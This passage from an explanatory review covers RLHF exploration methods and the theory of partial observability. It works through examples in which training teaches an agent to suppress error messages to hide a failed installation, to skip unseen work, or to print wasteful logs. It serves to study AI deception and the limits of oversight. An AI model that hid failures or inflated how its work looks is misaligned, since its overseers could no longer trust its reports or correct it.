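They then designed a family of bonuses that provably favour rare responses. On ordinary prompts the gains were small. With one model, the best new bonus raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0%, compared with 79.7% for XPO. The gains were larger in mathematics, where they trained only on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. On problems from a 2025 American competition, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23% to 29%. A program checked the answers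 instead of people, but the result fits the theory that exploration helps most when good responses are rare.

Even a genuine bonus for uncertainty can lead to useless comparisons, because it affects which responses the policy tries, but the evaluator's answer also depends on what they are compared with. In one example from *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025), response A is worth 1 and responses B and C are worth 0. The procedure is unsure how B and C compare with A, so it favours both of them. It then draws both sides of each comparison from the new policy and mostly compares B with C, which reveals nothing about A. Li and Yan proved that this can continue for exponentially many rounds.

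XPO compares each new response with one from the starting policy, which avoids that problem but can create another. Suppose the starting policy nearly always gives a response worth 0, while two rare responses are worth 10 and 8. If the evaluator's β is 1, they will choose the ordinary response over the first rare one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and over the second about once in 3,000. Telling the two rare responses apart this way would take thousands of judgments, because of the difficulty with measuring large gaps described in the previous section. If the evaluator compared the two directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time, and a few dozen judgments would be enough to identify it.

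Li and Yan suggest comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that the standard of comparison improves as the policy does. They prove that the total shortfall then depends only polynomially on every quantity in the problem, although the proof covers a simplified setting with no prompts and a fixed list of responses.

A few unlucky judgments can also make a policy stop producing a response too early. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating the bonus from past comparisons. The method represents each pair of responses as a list of numbers taken from inside the language model. Pairs unlike those that evaluators have already judged get a larger bonus, which shrinks as similar comparisons accumulate. In the paper's experiments, this method did better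 than earlier bonuses.

### When no deliberate exploration is needed

A procedure with no bonus can also be efficient. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. It fits scores to the choices so far and adopts the policy that would be best if those scores were exactly right. For each comparison, it draws one response from this policy and one from the starting policy. They proved that the procedure's regret, its total shortfall compared with using the best policy from the beginning, grows at most logarithmically with the number of comparisons. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall at most about doubles between a thousand comparisons and a million.

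The penalty for leaving the starting policy explains the apparent contradiction between this result and the proof by Xie and colleagues that passive exploration can take exponentially long. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty makes each response at most e^(1/λ) times and at least e^(-1/λ) times as likely as it was at the start. The same limits apply to every policy the greedy procedure adopts.

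Take again the response that the starting model gives once in 10,000 attempts, and suppose it scores 1 while all others score 0:

| λ | Largest possible change in a response's probability | How often the best policy gives the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | Once in 3,700 attempts |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 69% of the time |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | Almost always |

When λ is 1, failing to discover the rare response matters very little, because even the best policy hardly ever gives it. The penalty also keeps each response at no less than 37% of its original probability, however bad the early estimates are. Evaluators therefore continue to see every response and can correct those estimates, without any separate method for exploration.

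When λ is 0.05, the best policy gives the rare response almost every time, so a policy that misses it does much worse. An early mistake can also make a response hundreds of millions of times less likely, so the evaluator may never see it again. The guarantee from Wu and colleagues covers this case, but it includes a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 485 million here. Both proofs are correct, since greedy sampling is efficient as the number of comparisons grows but can be impractically slow when the penalty is weak.

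In small simulations with six possible actions and λ set to 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had only a slightly larger total shortfall than optimism. The theory predicts this for a strong penalty, but the result provides little evidence about weak ones.

Real systems often use weak penalties. Li and Yan cite values of λ between 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT. Its scores did not lie between 0 and 1, so the numbers in the table don't apply to it directly. The DeepMind experiment had no fixed limit of this kind, because its penalty pulled the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions, which can drift far from the starting policy over a long run. But a well-trained language model may already give good responses often, so there may be little to discover. How much exploration helps probably depends mostly on how often the starting model produces something people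 would like best.

### Learning the evaluator's mistakes faster

All these methods aim to learn what the evaluator would choose. In the DeepMind experiment, the same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned to satisfy that simulator, but not whether the simulator was right.

Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer the earlier contract summary, which misstates a deadline, to an accurate one. At first the reward models may disagree about this pair, so information-directed exploration selects it early. As evaluators compare the two summaries, every model's prediction moves towards 80%, the variance disappears, and the procedure selects other pairs. The models would eventually learn the same mistake from random sampling, but more slowly.

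Optimism brings a further risk because it steers the policy towards unfamiliar responses that might score higher than any so far. Some of these will be better, but others will have faults that the evaluator overlooks or cannot see, as in the cases in the next section. If the evaluator rewards a faulty response, training makes responses like it more common.

Selected pairs may also be harder for people to judge than random ones. Reward models often disagree about unusual responses or subtle differences, and a tired contractor might guess in these cases. The two 2026 studies with the largest savings don't show whether this happens, because AERO's evaluator was always consistent and the DeepMind simulator made errors only at the rate given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Singhal and colleagues say that testing with noisy or real human feedback is an important next step.

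Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI systems improve and their responses become more complex. They suggest that an AI could help, for example by writing an argument for why one response is better, which the evaluator would check. The evaluator's answer would then depend partly on how an AI had presented the choice.

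## Deception and overjustification when the evaluator cannot see everything

An AI agent often does much of its work out of the evaluator's sight. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up usually hasn't read the web pages behind it, and someone who asks an agent to install software may see only a short log. Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from such evaluators through RLHF. They kept the usual assumption of a single evaluator who has fixed goals and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, and changed only what the evaluator sees, which is now part of what happens while the agent sees all of it. They proved that training can then produce an agent that makes bad work look good, or one that wastes effort making good work visible.

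### Perceived return

People who see only part of a trajectory have to guess the rest. Suppose an evaluator reads a log with no errors in it. They think there is a 70% chance that everything worked, which would be worth 10 points to them, and a 30% chance that something failed without leaving a trace, which would be worth −5. On average they expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points. This is the perceived return. In general,

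G_obs(τ) = Σ b(τ′ | o(τ)) G(τ′)

Here τ is the trajectory that actually happened, and o(τ) is what the evaluator saw of it. The sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that might have happened. For each one, b is the probability that the evaluator gives it after seeing o(τ), and G is its true return. The evaluator then chooses between two trajectories by their perceived returns:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(β(G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)))

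Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen both trajectories in full. If the evaluator had, unlimited comparisons would determine the true return up to a constant. When the evaluator sees only part of each trajectory, they determine the perceived return up to a constant instead, so the trained policy maximises how good its behaviour looks on average. More data makes the estimate of perceived return more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true return.

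This result assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator, though different states may look alike. If observations vary at random, the recorded choices average over that randomness, and the fitted scores may not match the perceived return.

Emmons told Filan that perceived return can be wrong because evaluators misread the evidence or because they have too little of it, as when a robot works in a room with no camera. He also had in mind an AI that can calculate more than a person. A chess program may examine ten times as many continuations as its opponent, so in a sense it has access to facts about the position that the opponent doesn't. The theory doesn't model this case precisely, though.

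Perfectly informed beliefs would solve the problem. Lang and colleagues proved that if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the behaviour, and reasoned flawlessly about it, the average perceived return would equal the average true return, because misjudgements of single trajectories would cancel out. In practice, people give feedback before training has finished, and the policy changes in response to what they believe. If they trust clean logs, an agent can gain by hiding errors, which makes their trust mistaken.

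Evaluators can't always fix this by answering differently. In one of the paper's examples, no pattern of answers makes proper work the only best choice under the learned scores. The example has three options, which can stand for doing a job properly, faking it and leaving it undone. The proper job and the fake look identical, but the fake is worth no more than doing nothing. An attempt at the proper job occasionally fails visibly, leaving the job undone. If evaluators rate finished-looking work above undone work, faking scores highest because it never fails visibly. If they rate it below, doing nothing scores highest. If they rate the two equally, all three options score the same.

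### Four ways to change the evaluator's error

An evaluator can misjudge a trajectory in either direction, so Lang and colleagues defined an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

If a trajectory worth −5 looks like it is worth −2, the overestimation error is 3 and the underestimation error is 0. For a policy π, E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories it produces. Both averages can be positive, because a policy may look too good on some trajectories and too bad on others.

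Compared with some reference policy, a policy can raise or lower each error:

| | Raises the error, which misleads | Lowers the error, which informs |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Inflating | Disillusioning |
| Underestimation | Downplaying | Justifying |

Emmons illustrated inflating with a child who has to clean the house but wants to play, and so sweeps the dirt under the couch. Pointing out dirt that the parents had missed would be disillusioning them. Cleaning the attic without telling them would be downplaying, and taking them up to see it would be justifying.

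Inflating and justifying both make the work look better, so RLHF encourages both. Justifying is often welcome because it corrects a mistaken impression. In Emmons's example of taking it too far, a child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the cleaning. This slows the cleaning and disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television.

Write J(π) for a policy's average true return and J_obs(π) for its average perceived return. The exact definitions are:

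- A policy π exhibits **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if E⁺(π) is higher than the reference policy's E⁺ and J_obs(π) is higher than its J_obs.
- A policy π exhibits **overjustification** relative to a reference policy if E⁻(π) is lower than the reference policy's E⁻ and J(π) is lower than its J.

Deceptive inflation therefore requires perceived return to rise, but true return need not fall. Overjustification does require a loss of true return, which distinguishes it from useful information. Lang and colleagues took the name from psychology, where the overjustification effect is a loss of interest in a task after someone starts offering rewards for it.

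### At least one failure must occur

The paper's main result on these failures, Theorem 4.5, compares two policies. Let π\* be a policy with the highest possible true return, and let π_obs be a policy with the highest possible perceived return, which is what RLHF aims for. The theorem has three conditions:

- Observations are deterministic.
- π\* does not also have the highest possible perceived return.
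- π_obs does not also have the highest possible true return.

Then, relative to π\*, π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof takes four steps:

1. For any trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because one of the errors is zero and the other is the size of the difference. Taking averages gives E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for any policy π.
2. By the conditions, π_obs has a higher perceived return than π\* and a lower true return. The gap between perceived and true return is therefore larger for π_obs.
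3. Combining these two steps gives

   [E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π\*)] + [E⁻(π\*) − E⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π_obs)]

Both brackets on the right are positive, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive too.
4. If the first bracket on the left is positive, overestimation has risen. Perceived return has also risen, so this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen. True return has also fallen, so this is overjustification.

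The equation in step 3 also gives the size of the effect, since the total change in the evaluator's errors equals the perceived return gained plus the true return lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the part of this that matters most for safety: the gap between perceived and true return must widen by at least the true return lost. If a policy looks best but lowers its user's true return by 10 points, it must have shifted the user's judgment by at least 10 points in its own favour.

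Under the theorem, partial observability can be harmless, because RLHF can still find the best behaviour if that behaviour also looks best to the evaluator. Which failure occurs depends on what the evaluator believes, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. The theorem also assumes a policy that fully maximises perceived return, with unlimited comparisons and no penalty for departing from the starting model. Real training stops short of that, so the theorem gives the direction of the incentive but doesn't measure how far a given system will follow it.

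Little of the proof is specific to RLHF. Lang and colleagues showed that it also covers direct preference optimisation. Emmons thought that the same trade-off probably arises whenever a process selects what looks best to people, and the proof supports him because it applies to any policy that maximises perceived return, however the policy came to do so. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight (2025)*, a follow-up, treats both failures as possible results of ignoring the evaluator's beliefs during training. A later section covers training that accounts for those beliefs.

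### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's first worked example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver always installs and earns 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully earns 10 more, and a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to its command, which hides error messages but leaves success messages visible. Evaluators dislike hidden failures, so a hidden error loses a further r points, with r taken to be 1 here.

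The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the driver installation and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, or the CUDA installation may have failed silently. Let h be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a silent failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | 1 − 6h |
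| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, with the error visible | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, with the error suppressed | Driver installed | −5 | 1 − 6h |

Suppose CUDA installs half the time and h is 50%. Installing it openly has an average true return of 3.5, the best available, and the same perceived return. Suppressing errors lowers the true return to 3 but raises the perceived return to 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors, which is deceptive inflation. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, which is the 1 point gained in perceived return plus the half point lost in true return.

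The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure looks like −4 and a suppressed one looks like 1 − 6h, so suppression pays whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a short log conceals a failure still rewards the agent for concealing it, because a 20% chance that the agent merely stopped looks better than a certain failure. For other penalties, the threshold is

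h < 5 / (5 + r)

If hiding a failure subtracts 20 points instead of 1, the threshold falls to 20%. If r is 0, the agent gains from hiding a failure at any level of suspicion short of certainty. Hiding it then doesn't lower the true return, but it still meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it makes the evaluator more mistaken and the agent look better.

At the threshold, the two policies look equally good. Suppressing errors would then increase overestimation without increasing perceived return, which meets neither definition. The theorem's second condition excludes such ties.

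Above the threshold, RLHF selects installing CUDA openly, which also gives the highest true return when the installation works half the time. But the same suspicion leads to a worse choice when CUDA is unlikely to install, because trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than one in three. Suppose the chance is 10% and h is 90%. The agent should stop after the driver, for a true return of 1, but the evaluator sees a probable cover-up and estimates the return at −4.4. An open attempt has a true and perceived return of −2.5, so RLHF selects that. The installation will probably fail, but the visible error shows the evaluator that nothing was hidden. This is overjustification, and it reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 while lowering the true return by 3.5 points.

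Whatever the evaluator believes, RLHF would not train the agent to stop here. If the agent tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed, the log shows either a success or the same thing it would show if the agent had stopped. As long as success is possible, trying looks better on average than stopping.

### Printing a log that nobody wants

The second example starts with a good result that the evaluator can't see. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical calculation. A successful NumPy installation earns 5 more points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default, the installer prints an error if it fails and nothing if it succeeds. A "verbose" option prints a long log, which people would rather not read, so using it subtracts r points when the installation succeeds. Suppose that r is 1, as before, and that NumPy installs half the time.

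If the log mentions only Python, the agent may have installed NumPy quietly or not tried. Let d be the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success. A log like this then has a perceived return of 1 + 5d. The average returns are:

| What the agent does | True return | Perceived return if d is 10% | Perceived return if d is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
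| Installs NumPy with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Installing quietly gives the highest true return, 3. With a sceptical evaluator, for whom d is 10%, RLHF instead favours the verbose log. This is overjustification, because the verbose log reduces the underestimation error from 2.25 to 0 but also reduces the true return to 2.5.

With a trusting evaluator, for whom d is 90%, RLHF trains the agent to stop after Python. This produces the same log as a quiet success and avoids any risk of a visible error. Overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. Underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0 because the agent no longer does hidden good work that the evaluator could undervalue. The true return falls too, so the policy also meets the definition of overjustification, although that label is misleading here because the agent hasn't justified anything.

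If p is the chance that NumPy installs, the agent switches from verbose logging to stopping when

d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 30% with these numbers. On neither side of the threshold does RLHF choose the quiet installation. Stopping always looks better, since it produces the same log without the risk of an error. Finding the right level of trust therefore can't solve the problem in this example, although a high level of suspicion did solve it for CUDA when the installation worked half the time.

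An agent can also gain by hiding or revealing events it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, some tasks begin in a very bad state by chance. A useful next step would reveal the bad start, so RLHF trains the agent to skip that step. When the start is unusually good, RLHF can train the agent to take a harmful step because it reveals the good luck.

### How closely the experiments matched

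Lang and colleagues tested the thresholds by training agents on both installation tasks. They fixed the chance of success at 50% and varied the penalty r and the evaluator's belief. A simulated evaluator supplied the exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories. They then fitted a reward to each state, as standard RLHF does, and calculated the best policy for those rewards.

In the CUDA task, the agent switched from suppressing errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy task, the results matched the prediction in all but four settings, where the agent used the verbose log although the formula predicted that it would stop. A likely reason is that the theory assigns a separate score to each whole trajectory, while the experiment had to compute scores by adding up state rewards. In the NumPy task, no set of state rewards adds up to exactly the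 perceived returns, so the fitted rewards could only approximate them.

These experiments confirm that ordinary reward fitting produces the predicted behaviour in a tiny world with known beliefs. They do not show how often real evaluators hold beliefs on the wrong side of a threshold. A later section covers experiments with people and language models in which training taught the models to mislead their evaluators.

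### Deception without intent

Neither definition refers to what the agent wants or believes. Lang and colleagues based deceptive inflation on an earlier plain-English definition from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), under which a system is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. In the mathematical version, the rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the gain in perceived return represents the other outcome.

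The CUDA agent can learn to suppress errors through trial and error alone. Some of the commands it tries early in training happen to suppress them. When an installation fails with its errors suppressed, it receives a better rating than a failure with a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors every time.

Park and colleagues left intent out of their definition of deception because it is hard to tell whether AI systems have beliefs and desires. They argued that what matters for managing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Requiring a regular pattern also excludes accidents.

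*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises a dispute among philosophers over whether deception must be intentional. Some hold that it must, since otherwise honest mistakes would count. Others accept that a person can deceive by causing or maintaining a false belief, even without knowing that it is false. On the stricter view, the CUDA agent misleads people without deceiving them. The theorem does not depend on which definition is used, and the user is equally misinformed under both.

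Filan suggested that if a definition of deception doesn't require intent, a policy might count as deceptive just because the evaluator is bad at forming beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, leading its owner to conclude that it has cleaned the whole house. He replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training has selected the behaviour. A robot that opened the door once by chance would not have deceived anyone in the usual sense. But if opening the door reliably earned a thumbs up, RLHF would reinforce it, and the robot would open refrigerators instead of cleaning.

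*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title as the one by Park and colleagues, describes work on "deceptive reinforcement learning", in which designers explicitly reward an agent for manipulating an observer's beliefs. The CUDA agent instead receives a reward for work that looks good, and causing false beliefs is sometimes the easiest way to get it.

### The truly best policy as the standard

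The theorem and both installation examples compare a policy with the one that is truly best for the person. Emmons explained this choice with a thought experiment in which someone wants to know which name is on page 79 of a phone book. An agent that stands still teaches the person nothing, while another agent could read the whole book aloud, but it would be strange to call the first agent deceptive for that reason. The paper's definitions count only errors about return, so names that the person doesn't care about are irrelevant. The standard is also an agent that does the task as well as possible rather than one that teaches as much as possible.

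This standard permits some false beliefs, because even the best policy may look better than it is. Suppose two outcomes look the same to the evaluator. One is slightly more valuable, but attempts to reach it usually end badly, so the best policy aims for the other, safer one. The evaluator overrates the result because it might be the more valuable outcome. This doesn't count as deceptive inflation, because the agent is following the best policy.

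Filan raised the opposite worry, that the best policy might explain difficult things extremely well, and an ordinary agent that explained less could then count as deceptive for falling short of an ideal it couldn't reach. Emmons said the team had considered letting people choose their own reference policy, such as a competent helper with no special gift for teaching. The team decided against publishing that version because changing the reference policy can completely change what the definition means.

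Emmons also believed, without having checked, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy, and the NumPy example shows that he was right. With the sceptical evaluator, RLHF chooses the verbose log, which is not the best policy. But the verbose log has a higher true return than stopping after Python (2.5 instead of 1) and a lower overestimation error (0 instead of 0.5), so it exhibits neither failure relative to that policy. The proof does work for any reference policy that is truly better than the trained one but looks worse to the evaluator.

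Under another possible standard, from *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024), a speaker is deceptive if the listener would have done better with no communication, acting on the beliefs they started with. The researchers asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of short exchanges, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. A score that combined harm to the listener's beliefs with harm to their outcomes correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 for the house sale, but only 0.37 for advice from a nutritionist. One drawback of this standard is that it considers only the overall effect, so a seller who told a buyer one very useful truth and one damaging lie could be classed as helpful.

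In a 2025 study, Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception without a reference policy, by comparing the listener's beliefs directly with the truth. Their measure matched people's judgments of deception more closely than the existing measures they tested. In the NumPy task, however, it would count the quiet installation as misleading, because a sceptical evaluator wrongly concludes that the agent skipped NumPy. An agent trained to score well on this measure would therefore have a reason to print the verbose log. That is a failure under Lang and colleagues' definitions, but showing good work can be valuable while an agent is still learning what people want, as a later section explains.

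All of the paper's definitions depend on the return, so they miss anything the return leaves out. *RLHS (2025)* points out that the theory considers only the interaction, not how a false belief affects the user's later decisions and well-being. Someone who thinks the agent merely skipped CUDA won't look for damage left by a failed installation. The example accounts for that only if the penalty r is large enough to cover it.

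## Showing good work so that it can be rewarded

An agent that overjustifies spends some of a person's time or money on showing them good work. This lowers the true return, so it counts as a failure, but people often want to know what an agent has been doing. Filan raised this with Emmons, saying he liked the idea of a robot making an effort to keep him informed because he worries about AI systems doing things wrong. Their conversation produced two explanations of why an agent would make that effort, and the explanations differ on whether this use of time or money should ever end.

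### A tax or a lesson

Filan explained that an evaluator who suspects the agent of neglecting the job and hiding the evidence will mark down any work they can't see, so the agent has to prove that it behaved well. It wouldn't need to if evaluators didn't have to worry about deceptive inflation. Emmons agreed that the evaluator's caution creates this extra burden, but he took back the word "paranoid" because the caution may be entirely reasonable.

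Emmons added that the agent may not know at the start what people want. Suppose a robot washes the dishes in a room with no camera. Nobody can tell the robot that it did the right thing until someone finds out what it did. The robot could come out holding a clean porcelain plate, which takes time and risks breaking the plate, but then the person can reward the washing. The robot shows the plate to learn whether the person wanted the dishes washed, and once it has learned this, it could stop showing its work.

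Filan called the tax an equilibrium view, about what the evaluator should believe once training has settled down, and the lesson a dynamic view, about how anyone discovers that something is good. Both views can apply to the same plate on the first evening. After a hundred evenings of praise, though, the robot has had plenty of chances to learn that people like clean dishes. If it still carries a plate through the living room every night, doing so has become a tax and is no longer a lesson. Plain RLHF tends to produce this result because of how it ranks behaviour.

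### Why unseen work never comes first

Emmons explained that when observations are deterministic, RLHF in effect ranks every trajectory by its perceived return and picks the top one. Clean and dirty dishes in the closed room look the same to the person, so they get the same rating. If leaving the dishes dirty has any visible advantage, such as freeing the robot sooner, the clean ones rank lower. The top trajectory is then one in which either the person sees the plate or the robot does nothing.

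Good work that the human can't see can at best tie for first place with skipping the work, and only if the evaluator is very trusting and skipping has no visible advantage. Even the smallest visible saving from skipping makes the unseen work rank lower. Emmons's statement that such work will never reach the top is therefore slightly too strong.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose an agent is supposed to back up a person's files overnight. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the backup is worth 4 points to the evaluator, who can't see whether it happened. The agent can show its work by printing a long report, but reading it takes time that the evaluator values at 1 point. Skipping the backup saves 0.2 points on the electricity bill. The evaluator likes the smaller bill but doesn't take it as a sign that the agent skipped the job. Let q be the probability the evaluator assigns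 to the agent having done the backup when the log contains no report.

| What the agent does | True return | Perceived return | If q is 50% | If q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works silently | 4 | 4q | 2 | 3.6 |
| Works and shows it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skips the work | 0.2 | 4q + 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Doing the work silently is truly best, but it looks 0.2 points worse to the evaluator than skipping the work at every level of trust, so RLHF never selects it. Showing the work looks better than skipping it when 3 is greater than 4q + 0.2, which means when the evaluator's trust, q, is below 0.7. RLHF then produces an agent that prints the report, and the result is 1 point worse than silent work because of overjustification. If q is above 0.7, RLHF produces an agent that makes no backups, and deceptive inflation raises the loss to 3.8 points.

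This is a simpler version of the NumPy task from Lang and colleagues, without the risk of a failed installation. In the NumPy task, the switch from showing to skipping came at 30%.

### Trust that refutes itself

Suppose the evaluator sets q at 0.9. RLHF trains the agent to skip the backup, so every silent log now comes from a night without a backup, and the correct value of q is zero. Eventually the evaluator needs a lost file and finds this out. Once q falls below 0.7, further training produces an agent that prints the report.

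An evaluator who starts at 50% never gets this surprise, because the agent shows its work every time and no silent log appears to contradict the belief. At exactly 70%, showing the work and skipping it are each worth 3 points, but silent work appears to be worth only 2.8, so any silent log would still mean a missing backup. Showing the work is therefore the only outcome consistent with accurate beliefs.

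The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose a half-trained agent never prints reports and makes the backup on 80% of nights. A well-informed evaluator sets q at 80%. Skipping the backup then looks best, at 3.4 points, so the agent skips it more often. Once fewer than 70% of silent logs come from nights with a backup, printing the report looks best, and training moves the agent towards it.

This is consistent with the proof by Lang and colleagues that an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons flawlessly judges it correctly on average. If the evaluator knows that the agent always works silently, q is 1 and the evaluator correctly values silent work at 4 points. But the evaluator would then value skipping at 4.2. The evaluator is right about the policy they have in mind but can be misled by a different policy that leaves the same log.

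Filan said that if he thinks a robot has an 80% chance of being deceptive, it will overjustify, and if he thinks the chance is 1%, it will deceive him. To be right, he has to find beliefs that produce a robot that matches them. Emmons said the team had thought about this as a game in which the human first decides how to interpret observations and training then produces a policy in response. They called this "strategically choosing B", where B stands for the belief.

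In the backup example, q is easy to choose because every value below 0.7 gives the same true return of 3. A developer would only need to tell evaluators to rate unreported work as if the agent had not done it, whatever they privately think. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, it is safer to err towards suspicion, since too much suspicion loses 1 point and too little loses 3.8.

That advice depends on the numbers, though, because suspicion does little harm only when the agent can answer it without losing much reward. In the CUDA task, when the installation was unlikely to succeed, heavy suspicion led the agent to attempt it anyway, with a loss of 3.5 points.

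### Who pays for the proof

Overjustification reminded Filan of costly signalling, the economic theory of how people pay to demonstrate qualities that others can't see. In the classic model, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers can't tell which applicants are productive. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make workers more productive in this model, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half.

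Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. An able worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after the cost of studying, which is more than 1, so able workers study. A less able worker who studied would end up with 0.5, so less able workers don't. Employers then find that educated workers are the productive ones, which is why Spence called such beliefs self-confirming. The signal can still be wasteful. If the two groups were equally large and nobody could signal, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with here.

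The evaluator's distrust can confirm itself in the same way. Spence noted that some combinations of signals may never appear in a particular job market, so employers get no data that could correct their beliefs about those combinations. He thought this could sustain discrimination against certain groups. Likewise, an evaluator who sees only documented work never finds out whether undocumented work would have been sound. Even if a developer later started from an agent inclined to work whether or not anyone was watching, RLHF with the same evaluator would still teach it to print reports.

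Emmons pointed out that an applicant pays for their own education, whereas an RLHF agent gains from the display while the human loses, because the agent's reward is the human's estimate. With q at 50%, printing the report raises the agent's score from 2 to 3 and lowers the evaluator's true return from 4 to 3. Filan broadly agreed, but noted that the answer depends on which objective counts as the agent's. One could also say that the agent loses, because it fails at the goal its designers meant it to have.

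A student stops studying when the drawbacks outweigh the higher wage, but an agent is limited in this way only by drawbacks that the evaluator notices. If producing the report also did 6 points of damage that the evaluator didn't see or suspect, documented work would still look worth 3 but actually be worth −3. The agent would still print the report whenever q was below 0.7.

The backup report also differs from a diploma in that an agent can't produce it without doing the work. In Spence's model anyone can get an education, so it works as a signal only because it costs abler people less. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) is a closer match. It studies sellers who can disclose the quality of their goods at a cost but can't misrepresent it, and concludes that they disclose more than is best for society. It proposes that the government subsidise sales made without disclosure.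 The equivalent in RLHF would be to give extra credit to logs that don't report the work. That would backfire, because an agent rewarded for not reporting its work can stop doing it, whereas a seller's goods stay the same whether or not their quality is disclosed.

Jovanovic warned that his results seem to depend on misrepresentation being impossible. The backup example also depends on this. An agent that can write a convincing report without making a backup can avoid both doing the work and admitting that it didn't.

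### Learning the lesson and dropping the display

Emmons suggested a way for the agent to learn from displays without having to keep making them. Once people have ranked whole trajectories, the agent could work out how much each state contributed to the ranking. It might find that people liked the evenings with the plate because the dishes were clean, but disliked having the plate carried past them. It could then wash the dishes and leave them where they were.

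Whether this works depends on how the procedure interprets ratings of work the evaluator didn't see. With q at 50%, the three options in the backup example get ratings of 2, 3 and 2.2. A procedure that assumes the evaluator saw everything can fit these ratings perfectly by assigning a value to every state. But it wrongly infers that people enjoy long reports, because printing the report raised the rating by 1, and that they prefer not to have a backup, because skipping it raised the rating by 0.2.

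A better procedure would treat the rating of 2 as a guess. The evaluator thought there was an even chance that the agent had done the work, so the rating is half the value of a backup. Write w for that value and c for the cost of the report. Printing the report changed the rating from w/2 to w − c, an increase of 1, so

w/2 − c = 1

This equation allows several possibilities, including a backup worth 2 and a report the evaluator doesn't mind. But suppose the evaluator has also watched in person as the agent made a backup, and rated that job 1 point lower when it came with a report. Then c is 1 and w is 4. The agent can now work silently because it has inferred that the evaluator wants this, even though this evaluator would rate the result at only 2.

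Experiments by Lang and colleagues support the distinction. Their standard learner already estimated a reward for each state, as Emmons's suggestion requires, but in the NumPy task it didn't choose the quiet installation with either the sceptical or the trusting evaluator. A learner that also knew the evaluator's exact beliefs chose it with both. The beliefs of real evaluators are much harder to know, which is the main difficulty for the methods in the next section.

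### Asking a question and ignoring the answer

If showing good work takes a lot of effort, an agent might instead ask what the person wants. Filan wondered how many of these problems would remain if it could ask. Emmons thought that questions might solve them for an agent that infers the person's goals (covered in a later section), provided that it asks during training and the answers are informative enough. For plain RLHF, Filan guessed that the agent would ask, ignore the answer and do the easiest thing that looked right, and Emmons agreed. RLHF searches for the trajectory with the best feedback and has no mechanism for using what someone said in one trajectory to choose among others.

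Suppose the backup agent asks for instructions, which takes 0.1 points from the evaluator, and is told to make the backup without writing a report. With q at 50%, silent work now looks worth 1.9, documented work 2.9 and skipping 2.1. The ranking hasn't changed, even though the instructions were clear, because the evaluator still can't see whether the agent followed them.

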